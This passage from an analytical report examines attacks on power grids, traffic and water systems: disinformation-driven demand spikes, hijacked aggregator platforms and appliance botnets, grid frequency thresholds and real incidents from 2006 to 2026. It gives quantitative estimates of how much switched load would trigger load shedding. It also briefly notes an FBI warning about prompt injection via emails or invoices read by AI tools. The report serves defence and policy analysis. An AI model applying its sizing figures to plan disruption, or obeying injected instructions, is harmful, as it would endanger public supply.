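Enron illustrates the financial motive better than the market attacks on test networks described earlier, because it made real money. Its traders were registered participants who committed fraud by submitting valid schedules in which they misrepresented their plans. They did not have to falsify a meter or hide from the operator.

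### False discounts for electricity

An attacker could also increase demand by deceiving customers. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines fake messages that offer households cheap electricity during peak demand. People who act on them shift flexible uses, especially electric-car charging, into the hours when the grid has the least spare capacity.

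The researchers simulated the local grid of Greater London. Detailed data on the real network is not public, so they built a model from street maps, assuming that power lines follow roads. A line in the model disconnected if its load rose more than 10% above its normal peak, and every line it fed lost power too.

Car chargers matter because they draw a lot of power compared with a home's other uses. Suppose a line serves 1,000 homes with a combined normal peak of 1,500 kW. If the line has a 10% margin, or 150 kW, 22 extra chargers drawing 7 kW each would exceed it. If 200 of the homes have electric cars, those 22 chargers belong to about one owner in nine. With a 20% margin, it would take 43 chargers, or more than one owner in five.

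The London model was just as sensitive to the margin. With a 10% margin, electric cars in 20% of homes, and 17% of people acting on the message, 35.4% of customers lost power. A 15% margin reduced this to 5.9%, and a 20% margin to 1.4%.

To estimate how many people would respond, Raman and colleagues showed a message offering a 50% electricity discount from 8 pm to 10 pm to 5,124 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message. The researchers turned the ratings into probabilities and simulated one round of forwarding. In the simulation, between 3.2% and 26.8% of the population acted on the message, depending on the assumptions.

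The top of that range is hard to believe. It assumes that 30% of the population receives the original message, so a response of 26.8% equals nearly nine people for every ten original recipients. Some of those people would have been forwarded the message, but the figure also depends on people doing what they told a survey they would do. Raman and colleagues allowed for exaggeration by also squaring or cubing the ratings, so that 5 out of 10 became a 25% or 12.5% chance instead of 50%. However, a rating of 10 out of 10 still counts as a certainty after this correction. A high rating is easy to give, but to act on the message people have to remember it that evening, be at home and have something large to switch on.

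When 30% of people received the message and 15% of homes had electric cars, the most cautious assumptions gave a response of 9.4%, and 5.6% of residents lost power. Under the most generous assumptions, everyone did. The range is so wide that the results are of little use for predicting what would happen in a real city.

The state of the grid affected the result even more than the number of people persuaded. If London had not upgraded its grid between 2020 and 2025, a 5% response would have been enough to black out the whole modelled area. If it had already upgraded for the electric cars expected by 2030, even a 100% response would have cut off fewer than 20% of residents. The model left out any response by the utility. The study gives good evidence that synchronised demand is dangerous when lines have little spare capacity, but much weaker evidence that a text message could synchronise enough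 people.

### When everyone is honest

Walz compared the San Francisco stunt to the end of a big concert, according to Futurism's *End of the Road*. The comparison is a good test of the concept of false demand, because thousands of honest people can cause the same congestion as a group of pranksters.

Suppose a main road always takes 15 minutes. A side street takes 8 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars that use it per hour. A navigation app finds the side street empty and recommends it to 600 drivers in the next hour. Their trip takes 8 + 12 = 20 minutes, five minutes longer than the main road. If the app had sent only 350 of them down the side street, both routes would have taken 15 minutes.

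Every driver in this example wanted to travel and nobody lied, so this is not false demand, even though the street is just as full. The problem is that everyone got the same advice. Something similar already happens without a prank. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* quotes San Francisco residents who complain that Waymo cars keep getting stuck in their dead-end streets.

The false discount falls between the two. The households want the cheap electricity, but only because someone has deceived them. A real utility could overload the same lines without deceiving anyone if it offered every customer the same discount at 8 pm.

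An operator therefore cannot identify an attack from the congestion alone. It needs evidence about the requests, such as whether the customers turned up. But it can limit the harm without that evidence. For example, a dispatcher that never sends more than ten cars into a dead-end street limits congestion there whether the requests come from concertgoers or pranksters.

### Identity checks, deposits and request limits

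Identity checks work best against an attacker who pretends to be many people. In a Sybil attack, one participant creates many false identities. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) describes a version in which a single vehicle broadcasts as a cluster of vehicles to simulate congestion. Requiring a separate certificate for each vehicle makes this harder but not impossible, because attackers can clone certificates or exploit delays in cancelling them. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) therefore recommends also recognising transmitters by the physical characteristics of their signals. Making vehicles easier to identify reduces honest drivers' privacy, because it also makes them easier to track.

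Identity checks do little to stop a real participant from lying. Walz's group were paying customers, Enron was a registered trader, and the attacker's vehicle in the I-SIG study had a valid certificate.

A deposit or no-show fee makes lying more expensive, but it also penalises honest mistakes:

attacker's cost = number of false requests × fee

honest user's average cost per request = chance of missing the ride × fee

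With a $5 no-show fee, fifty false orders cost $250, and an honest customer who misses one ride in fifty pays an average of 10 cents per ride. A $50 fee would raise the cost of the false orders to $2,500 and the honest customer's average to $1. That might deter fifty friends, but it would not deter a government or a well-funded group. A single $50 charge would also hurt a poor customer far more than an extra $1 on each of fifty rides. In electricity markets, the operator can instead withhold payment until meters confirm that a trader has relieved the congestion. Honest traders would then wait longer for their money and might lose some of it if their customers' demand changed unexpectedly.

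Fees do not help where people supply information for free, as with phone locations and vehicle messages. The operator has to compare these reports with something the sender does not control. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Shen, Wan and colleagues) uses roadside sensors such as cameras to check what vehicles report to I-SIG. Cameras cover about 100 metres and the radios 300 metres or more, so the method uses models of normal driving to check vehicles beyond camera range. In simulation, it caught at least 95% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of up to 7%.

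That rate could be a serious problem if the penalty is losing a certificate. If it applied to individual vehicles, and one vehicle in 1,000 were lying, the system would wrongly accuse about 70 honest drivers for each attacker it caught. The operator could instead ignore a suspicious report for one signal cycle, which is a much milder response, and save permanent penalties for vehicles that repeatedly fail the check.

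Huang and colleagues suggest adding random variation to the signal plans to make it harder for attackers to learn how the system works. This would make the lights less efficient every day and might achieve little. In an experiment by Saleh and colleagues, an attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always reported the longest queue did as much damage as one who had an imitation of the controller. Saleh and colleagues propose checking whether a reported queue has grown faster than real traffic could, which would at least force an attacker to inflate the queue more gradually.

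How well a request limit works depends on what the operator counts. A limit of one active order per account would not have stopped Walz's group, because each person needed only one. A limit per street would have worked, but an attacker could fill the quota with false orders and shut out the people who live there, including those who cannot walk to the next street. Waymo's shutdown had a similar effect, since anyone nearby who wanted a ride that night had to find another way to travel. It would be better for the operator to limit how many cars wait in the street at once and send the rest to pick up passengers around the corner. Honest customers would walk a little farther on busy nights, but they would still get a ride.

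## Taking over the commands sent to many devices at once

The false discount in the London study works only if thousands of people act on it. An attacker who controls the software that already switches their car chargers, heat pumps and batteries on and off can change the electricity use of many devices at once without persuading anyone. Researchers call this a load-altering attack.

### Aggregators and cloud platforms

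An aggregator is a company that controls many small batteries, chargers or appliances as one resource. One home battery is too small for a grid operator to deal with, but an aggregator can sell the combined response of thousands. Such a group is often called a virtual power plant because it offers electricity or reserve as a power station would. Manufacturers also run cloud platforms that connect to similarly large numbers of devices and let owners check their equipment from a phone and installers change its settings remotely. Many of these platforms serve solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses.

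The platform collects information such as the charge in each battery and the time each driver needs the car. A scheduling program, which acts as the allocator, combines this with electricity prices and requests from the grid operator to calculate how much power each device should draw or supply. It sends these targets to the devices over the internet, and the devices normally follow them.

A home charger draws about 7 kW, too little for any grid operator to notice. A platform that starts 100,000 of them together adds 700 MW of demand, nearly as much as a large gas-fired power station produces. Switching a 5 kW battery from supplying the grid to charging changes the balance between supply and demand by 10 kW, twice the battery's rated power.

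*Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can hold back genuine encrypted commands but can't read or change them. Stoll and colleagues found that doing this to one device has a negligible effect on the grid, but they project that doing it to several hundred thousand could cause load shedding. The projection starts from laboratory tests of single devices, and they are unsure whether what an attacker learned about one type of device would work on others.

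### What AI scheduling adds

An attacker who can already send commands from the platform can ignore its scheduler, so it makes no difference whether the scheduler uses AI. The frequency studies described below all assume the attacker controls the equipment from the start, and none involves AI.

AI matters more when the attacker cannot break into the system and has to manipulate its inputs instead. Suppose a scheduler manages 50,000 batteries of 5 kW each and relies on a false forecast that electricity will be very cheap for one hour. It may charge all of them in that hour, adding 250 MW of demand, and every command will be genuine. A conventional optimiser would make the same mistake with the same forecast. Using a neural network to forecast prices adds a further risk, because slightly altered inputs can make its forecasts wrong, as in the German factory experiment. Odd commands from a learned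 scheduler may also arouse less suspicion, as with other learned controllers.

### How an imbalance turns into a power cut

Spinning machines only slow the fall in frequency after a sudden jump in demand. Frequency response, the part of the reserve that acts automatically, is meant to stop the fall. Generators and batteries under contract raise their output as the frequency drops, and some large users cut their demand.

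Suppose the operator of a 50 Hz grid holds 1,000 MW of frequency response, which increases in proportion to the drop in frequency and reaches full output at 49.5 Hz. If demand jumps by 600 MW, the frequency settles at about 49.7 Hz, where the response covers the extra 600 MW. If demand jumps by 1,200 MW, the response is fully in use at 49.5 Hz and the grid is still 200 MW short. The frequency then keeps falling until staff find more supply or demand drops enough.

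In Britain, automatic load shedding starts when the grid frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, and the first stage disconnects about 5% of demand. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) explains that if the frequency falls below 47.5 Hz, large power stations disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole system can collapse. Too much supply is also dangerous because it raises the frequency, and power stations disconnect above 52 Hz.

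The damage is therefore not proportional to the number of devices an attacker controls. Customers notice nothing as long as the response covers the imbalance, but an imbalance slightly too large for it to cover can cut off a million of them.

### A model of Great Britain

Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, looked for this limit in a 36-zone model of the British grid published by NESO, the system operator. Demand in the model is about 40 GW. The researchers raised the load suddenly by different amounts until the frequency reached each of three thresholds, then repeated the test with batteries that respond automatically to a falling frequency.

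| Batteries | Added load to reach 49.8 Hz (edge of normal range) | Added load to reach 49.5 Hz (legal limit) | Added load to reach 48.8 Hz (load shedding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 MW | 900 MW | 1,027 MW |
| 400 MW | 807 MW | 1,116 MW | 1,431 MW |
| 500 MW | 881 MW | 1,174 MW | 1,541 MW |
| 600 MW | 910 MW | 1,222 MW | 1,633 MW |

Without batteries, 1,027 MW of added load was enough to start load shedding. That is 2.6% of demand, or about 147,000 home chargers starting together. The first 900 MW lowered the frequency by 0.5 Hz and the next 127 MW lowered it by another 0.7 Hz, as expected when the frequency response runs out. Each megawatt of batteries raised the shedding limit by about one megawatt, so batteries under an honest operator's control are a direct defence against hijacked ones.

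When the modelled grid's frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, shedding 5% of demand stopped the fall, and the frequency recovered without the grid collapsing. The British government wants to regulate companies that control large loads, and a limit of this kind could help it decide how large a company must be before the rules apply.

The model's weaknesses are that NESO based it on a 2013 plan of the network and that the researchers gave every conventional generator the same inertia relative to its size. The real grid now has less inertia. According to Maksud and Lakshminarayana, NESO used to keep at least 140,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy and now aims for 96,000. At the lower figure, a 1,000 MW shock initially makes the frequency fall at 0.26 Hz per second instead of 0.18.

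### The power cut of 9 August 2019

A real power cut, though not caused by an attack, offers a rough check on the model. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and two large power plants failed almost at once. The table follows the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, NESO's predecessor.

| What happened | Total supply lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
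| Lightning disconnected some small generators, and faults hit an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station | 1,131 MW | Frequency fell quickly |
| The rapid fall made more small generators disconnect | 1,481 MW | Frequency held at 49.1 Hz |
| Another turbine at the gas-fired station stopped | 1,691 MW | Frequency reached 48.8 Hz and load shedding began |

The operator was holding enough response for a loss of 1,000 MW, and 472 MW of batteries took part. With 500 MW of batteries, the model's limit is 1,541 MW, which is between the loss the real grid withstood and the loss it did not.

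The evidence for this match is weaker than it looks. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, puts the total loss before load shedding at 1,990 MW or more, partly because it counts small generators that dropped out at 49 Hz. By that count, the real limit could have been well above the model's. The losses also came in steps, and demand was only about 29 GW.

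The real event also shows how a grid can amplify a shock. Lightning and faults at the two plants removed 1,341 MW of the 1,691 MW lost. The other 350 MW was lost when safety settings disconnected small generators because the frequency was falling fast. An attacker who added 1,341 MW of load might have set off the same disconnections, which the simulations do not appear to include. Britain has since been changing those settings so that small generators stay connected through faster falls, which should reduce this weakness.

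Load shedding worked, but not as well as planned. Ofgem reports that load shedding removed 892 MW of demand from local networks and cut off 1.15 million customers. Load on the transmission grid fell by only about 350 MW, which suggests that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. Power was back within 45 minutes, but the railways took longer to recover. Some trains had shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and technicians had to restart 22 of them.

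### Sweden's flexible demand

Myrén and colleagues asked whether Sweden has enough remotely controllable equipment to cause a shock of this size. Swedish planners expected 1,747 MW of flexible capacity in 2025 and 8,000 MW by 2030. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive a sudden loss of up to 1,450 MW. To match that loss, an attacker would have needed to control 83% of the flexible capacity in 2025, but would need only 18% in 2030.

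Equipment for making hydrogen accounts for 4,400 MW of the 2030 figure, which is more than half. This equipment is in large industrial plants, which can afford better security than households can. An attacker who could not control those plants would need 40% of the remaining 3,600 MW. The figures are also national totals that include equipment controlled by different companies, and no single platform has access to all of it.

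An attack that matched the design loss would not necessarily cut off any customers. Sweden's grid has withstood three shocks of about that size or larger without automatically disconnecting customers, which would have begun if the frequency had fallen to 48.8 Hz.

| Event | Imbalance | Lowest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor disconnected, 2011 | 1,400 MW | 49.36 Hz |
| Fault on the Nordlink power cable, February 2023 | 1,675 MW | 49.41 Hz |
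| Two reactors and other generators disconnected, April 2023 | 2,130 MW | 49.3 Hz |

Myrén and colleagues simulated attacks of the same sizes on a simple nine-point grid that they had chosen because it reproduced the 2011 event well. From these and further simulations they derived a rule:

lowest frequency = 49.92 − 0.06 × attack size

By this rule, reaching 48.8 Hz takes an attack of about 19% of average generation. That was roughly 3,300 MW in 2025, nearly twice that year's flexible capacity. If generation grows in line with forecast demand, it will be about 4,800 MW in 2030, or 60% of that year's flexible capacity. The true figures could be lower, because a straight line does not account for the response running out, as it seems to in the British model.

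The researchers conclude that the flexible capacity available in 2025 could already be enough to disrupt the Swedish grid nationally. This is reasonable if disruption means pushing the frequency below 49.5 Hz and using up reserves. It is much less convincing as a warning of a national blackout, although the forecast growth would reduce the safety margin by 2030.

### The dispute over hijacked appliances

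An attacker might also bypass the platforms and hijack appliances directly to build a botnet, a large group of compromised devices that follow one attacker's commands. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) made this idea well known with two results. In a small model grid, a sudden 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1% rise started a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of the load lost power.

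The first result needed only 90,000 air conditioners because the model grid was tiny. At 1 kW each, they add 90 MW, a 30% rise on total demand of about 300 MW. The same percentage rise on a 40 GW grid would take 12 million air conditioners. The Polish result is more worrying because it needed only about 210,000. That result depends on how soon overloaded lines disconnect and push their power onto other lines.

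Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argued that the earlier study had left out much of the equipment that stops such cascades. It calculated frequency and line flows separately, on different grids, so load shedding could not relieve the overloaded lines. It also did not model how long protective relays wait before disconnecting a line. Relays tolerate a small overload for longer than a large one, which leaves time for the flows to change.

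The researchers added these protections to a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The attacks from the 2018 study no longer caused a blackout, so they designed stronger ones. Even with more than eight million hijacked air conditioners, the worst results were controlled load shedding and a grid that split into separate islands. Each island kept running, but with less protection against the next fault.

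The 2019 study is the better guide to a large, well-protected grid because it models the sequence of events that decides the outcome. However, it assumes that protection works as designed. The British power cut partly supports that assumption, since the first stage of shedding was enough even though small generators dropped out unexpectedly. An engineer would say the protection worked if it saved the grid by cutting off a million customers, but an attacker might also be satisfied with that result.

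Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, one of whom also worked on the 2019 study, argue in *MaDIoT 2.0* that an attacker who knows more about the grid can do more damage than the 2019 result implied. Such an attack is harder to prepare because it requires that knowledge, so it is a bigger concern with government hackers than with an ordinary criminal who rents out a botnet.

### Why recent studies disagree

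Some newer studies find little harm. In *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure*, Hacker, Sen and colleagues (2024) simulated a German-style local network with 7,823 households. Three manufacturers' platforms controlled the homes' energy systems, with assumed shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The researchers took over each platform in turn and set every device it controlled to its maximum or minimum power. No line, transformer or voltage went outside its limits, and the load on any one neighbourhood transformer rose by at most 0.182 MW.

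This is good evidence that a local network can absorb such an attack, at least if it has as much spare capacity as the modelled network. It does not test the effect on frequency, which depends on total supply and demand across the whole grid. A platform that caused no trouble in any one district could still shift the national frequency if it controlled devices in enough districts.

*GRID-MRI* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, 2026) tested a standard 39-point grid with nine large solar plants and a winter demand of about 7,600 MW. Losing one 190 MW plant lowered the frequency by only 0.06 Hz. Losing six at once, a total of 1,115 MW, made the grid collapse, even though the sum of the six individual effects had indicated that it would stay stable.

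Losing six plants was a severe test because it removed about 15% of supply. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos also count a 1 Hz fall in frequency as a collapse, and they do not describe any load shedding, the protection that made a large difference in the 2019 botnet study. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that testing plants one at a time is misleading than that a real grid would have blacked out.

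Inverters can also do local harm with much less power, because they affect voltage as well as frequency. They can supply or absorb reactive power, which does no useful work itself but helps hold voltage steady. Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, simulated the misuse of 41.1 MW of solar equipment on a research model of the grid on Oahu, Hawaii. Voltage fell more than 10% below normal at 18 of the 37 connection points, and 6 of the 89 lines overloaded. Their program searched for the most harmful settings, so the researchers describe the result as an upper limit. Hacker and colleagues changed only how much real power devices drew or supplied, which may help explain their milder result.

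The harm can also be financial. Pan, Lakshminarayana and Konstantinou (2025), in *Cyber Insurance Design for Load Variation and Load Curtailment in Distribution Grids*, found that swings in demand of up to 30% could double the daily operating cost of a local grid supplied by solar power, batteries and market purchases. In the 2018 botnet study, a 5% rise in demand at peak times raised generating costs by 20%, which would benefit the owners of the reserve power stations.

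### How few suppliers there are

An attack on a platform can reach only the equipment that the platform controls, so its potential scale depends on the platform's market share. The ten largest makers of solar inverters account for at least 86% of worldwide shipments, an average of at least 8.6% each, according to industry figures cited by Raymaker and colleagues. Comparable figures for the platforms that control chargers, heat pumps and home batteries are hard to find, and the 50%, 30% and 20% shares in the German-style simulation are assumptions.

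Shipments are only a rough guide to how much power an attacker could switch off. A better estimate is:

power at risk = installed capacity × maker's share × share connected to its platform × current output

Suppose a country has 10,000 MW of solar panels, 60% of each maker's inverters connect to the maker's platform, and the panels are producing 70% of their maximum. A maker with 8.6% of the market could lose control of about 360 MW. One with 25% could lose control of 1,050 MW, slightly more than the British model could withstand without batteries. At night the figure would be zero for solar panels, but not for batteries or chargers.

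An inverter maker's share can be much larger in one country than it is worldwide. Some brands also sell equipment made by another company, so a flaw found in one brand can affect others. A maker's share is also a poor guide to how many inverters attackers can reach directly over the internet, as they did in the attack on Polish wind and solar sites. Raymaker and colleagues found 66,379 exposed solar devices worldwide, at least 11,826 of them associated with known security flaws.

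Grid operators could ask each platform how many megawatts it can switch at once and compare the answer with the reserve they hold. Spreading the same equipment among more suppliers would reduce the largest possible loss from one break-in, but it would also give attackers more companies to try, including small ones with little money for security.

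## What recorded attacks on infrastructure show

A researcher can give a simulated attacker any knowledge and access the experiment needs. In a real attack, someone has to obtain both and use them before staff intervene. Four questions help to compare real incidents:

- Did the attackers reach an allocator, or only the equipment that carries out its orders?
- Did they use AI as a tool, or attack an AI system?
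- Did they change who received power, water or road space?
- What limited the harm?

The first and third questions can have different answers. For example, an attacker who opens a circuit breaker can cut off a district's power without tampering with the software that allocates it.

### Two engineers in Los Angeles

In August 2006, just before a strike by their union, two Los Angeles traffic engineers got into the computer system that controls the city's signals, even though the city had blocked engineers' access as a precaution. According to prosecutors, they disconnected the signal controllers at four busy junctions. The Los Angeles Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the engineers had lengthened the red lights on the most congested approaches. Prosecutors knew of no accidents, but the city needed four days to get the system back to normal. Both engineers pleaded guilty.

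This is a clear case of intruders reaching an allocator, and it involved no AI. The attack depended largely on the engineers' professional knowledge of which few junctions, out of thousands, would hold up the most traffic. An outsider with the same access would have had to find that out first. The harm stayed local because the engineers interfered with only four junctions.

### Ukraine's grid in 2015

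On 23 December 2015, about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine lost power. American investigators who visited the companies concluded that outsiders had used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers remotely, striking all three within half an hour. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged communications equipment at substations, so staff could not reverse the commands from the control room.

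The control software carried out switching orders but did not allocate power, so the attackers had no allocation calculation to manipulate and no need to make their orders look sensible. Staff at one company watched the cursor move across a screen as an attacker opened the breakers.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within hours. The companies had to run parts of their networks without full remote control for much longer. A company with too few crews, or with breakers that nobody could close by hand, would have taken longer to restore power.

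A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time malicious software sent the commands itself. The attack was automated but did not use AI, because the software followed instructions its developers had written in advance and had not learned from data.

Attribution took years. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks.

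### A valve in Norway and thirty sites in Poland

On 7 April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and about four hours passed before anyone noticed. Norwegian media put the extra flow at 497 litres a second, or about 7,200 cubic metres over four hours. The riverbed could carry about 20,000 litres a second, so the extra water used about 2.5% of its capacity, and nobody was hurt.

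The intruders reached the valve's control panel, apparently because it had a weak password. They changed how much water the dam released, and the attack did not involve an allocator or any AI. The outcome was mild because of the size of the valve and the river. The same access to a large gate above a town would have been far more dangerous. In August 2025, the head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

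On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat-and-power plant that serves almost half a million customers, according to CERT Polska, the national incident-response team. NESO cites the attack as a warning of what can happen if the energy industry does not build security into its many small, scattered sources of power.

At the wind and solar sites, the attackers damaged equipment that linked each site to the grid company. The company could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity. At the heat-and-power plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data, and the plant kept supplying heat. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable at that time even if all the wind and solar sites had stopped.

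The attackers did not change anyone's supply. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had helped to write the data-destroying program used against the manufacturer. If so, AI was a tool in one part of the operation, but not a target. Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found links to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service, while the security firm ESET pointed to one associated with Russian military intelligence.

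The attackers in Poland targeted the sites one at a time, and could reach so many because the sites had similar equipment with similar weaknesses. An attacker who controlled an aggregator could have switched off many such sites with valid commands.

### American water systems in 2026

In April 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran had caused disruption and financial losses. A larger wave of attacks began in late July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that attackers had hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, and CBS News soon raised the count to at least 12 (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*).

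The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) connected to the internet. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers changed the controllers' settings so that staff could neither monitor nor control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure, and others had flooding.

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) attributes the variation in damage partly to whether a PLC ran equipment or only monitored it, and to whether staff could switch to manual operation. Losing water pressure is also a health risk, because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports a brief boil-water notice in Clayton County, near Atlanta, and a brief state of emergency in Maple Plain, Minnesota.

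Stored water gave the town of Braham, Minnesota, time to restart its water plant after an attack. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, credit a water tower with keeping the town supplied. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that Braham's staff noticed a fault in the well that fills the tower, isolated the affected system and restarted the plant from a backup in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds two days' supply. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and staff ran the sites by hand until they had dealt with the breach.

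In these accounts, the attackers interfered with controllers rather than the software above them that schedules pumps or sets tank levels. This interrupted the supply in some towns, but not in most places. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told PBS News Hour's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states* that the attackers had taken disruptive action in only a very small number of cases.

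### Who attacked the water systems

In July, US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit in Minnesota but had not reached a definite conclusion. CyberScoop later reported that the US government had identified the hackers behind a series of attacks on water systems as Iranian, although President Donald Trump denied it.

*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes a sustained campaign against American and British water and energy organisations to the group CyberAv3ngers. In 2023 the group was known mainly for putting political messages on control screens. Unit 42 found that it had since moved on to manipulating safety controls.

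*Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes this as a new campaign by the group behind earlier attacks on American water utilities. However, Unit 42 studied activity from February 2025 to August 2026, according to a December article in The Hacker News. That period includes the July attacks, so they may belong to the same campaign. The findings strengthen the case against Iran but do not prove who was behind each incident.

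The Hacker News also links the group to October attacks meant to spoil food by targeting refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. Like the Polish and Minnesotan attacks, these relied on finding many poorly protected devices rather than one central system. All three support the earlier point that an attacker can reach many systems through shared weaknesses without compromising an allocator.

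### AI-written scripts and automated break-ins

On 19 August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs and disguising them as ordinary monitoring tools (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies said AI had greatly reduced the expertise and time such work requires. The targets included manufacturing, energy, water and chemical plants (NSA, 2026).

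U.S. agencies called the hacking of Siemens S7 PLCs an active threat, but they mostly described preparation. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* summarises the activity as reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

The warnings do not establish whether the attackers on the water systems used these scripts. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, writes that the scripts were aimed at a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. That is true of PLCs in general, but the August warning concerned Siemens equipment, and as of 30 July the FBI had seen the water attacks only on certain Rockwell Automation models. A connection is possible because Iranian hackers have targeted both companies' products. Experts told Sabin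 that AI was saving attackers time and effort without fundamentally changing how they break in.

On 5 December 2026, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It describes attackers using AI agents to automate several stages of an intrusion, from finding weaknesses to stealing data. The campaigns had been under way since at least October and affected several infrastructure sectors. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that the FBI says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. The term does not mean the attackers have a system more capable than any human.

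The technical evidence in the December warning concerns login pages, web applications and cloud accounts, which belong to office IT. It includes no changed dispatch order or stopped pump. Break-ins to office IT still matter to a utility because an attacker may cross the office network to reach its operational technology systems. The FBI did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell how close anyone came to reaching those systems.

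In the same document, the FBI briefly warns of prompt injection attacks on organisations' own AI tools, through the emails, invoices or customer tickets those tools read. It advises organisations to make sure the tools cannot change system settings without a person's approval. The document does not report a case in which such an attack affected a utility's operations.

### The British generator

In August 2026, the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed an incident and called the site a small-scale generator, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Energy minister Michael Shanks described the generator as tiny and said nobody had lost power, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran cyber attack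 targets small power generator*. Shanks did not comment on who was responsible.

According to Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings*, it is not publicly known how the attackers got in, which systems they reached or why the plant stopped. The attackers could have issued a stop command, or the operator could have shut the plant down as a precaution. The four-day shutdown might reflect serious damage, or a small company waiting for a specialist.

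Attribution is also uncertain. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* notes that almost everything known about the case comes from the Telegraph's report. It quotes Robert Lee, head of the industrial security firm Dragos: "It's probably Iran. But probably isn't enough in geopolitics." Another expert expressed medium confidence to Sabin that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

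Other security specialists worry that attackers could repeat the method at many small sites. In the British grid model described earlier, a sudden imbalance of 1,027 MW started load shedding when there were no batteries. As a rough illustration, if each generator produced 5 MW, an attacker would have to stop about 205 of them almost simultaneously to create that imbalance. The July incident is weak evidence that anyone could stop that many at once, particularly since nobody outside the investigation knows how it happened.

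### What the incidents have in common

The answers to the four questions are as follows.

| Incident | Reached an allocator? | AI involved? | Changed the supply? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles signals, 2006 | Yes, a conventional one | No | Yes, at four junctions | Few junctions affected |
| Ukraine, 2015 | No, control software that operated breakers | None reported | Yes, about 225,000 customers lost power | Crews closed breakers by hand |
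| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | No, one valve | None reported | Yes, extra water released | Small valve, large riverbed |
| Poland, December 2025 | None reported | Suspected in writing one tool | No | Sites kept running; security software blocked data destruction |
| US water systems, July 2026 | None reported | None confirmed | Yes, in some towns | Stored water, backups, manual operation |
| AI-written PLC scripts, August 2026 | None reported | Yes, as a tool | None confirmed | Mostly preparation so far |
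| British generator, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Generator stopped, but nobody lost power | Tiny share of national supply |
| Campaigns in FBI warning, December 2026 | None reported | Yes, as a tool | None reported | Not disclosed |

Only the Los Angeles engineers clearly gained access to an allocator, and they already knew the system from their jobs. Most of the other attackers who disrupted supply did so by operating or disabling equipment directly. This supports the objection that allocators are less appealing when easier targets exist, at least for attackers who want visible disruption.

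The public record of attacks on infrastructure contains much less evidence about attackers who want to raise costs, influence a market or remain unnoticed than about those who cause obvious disruption. Stopping a pump or opening a breaker soon attracts attention, so many of the recorded attackers did not mind being discovered. An attacker who changed a forecast by 3% would be much less likely to appear in the record.

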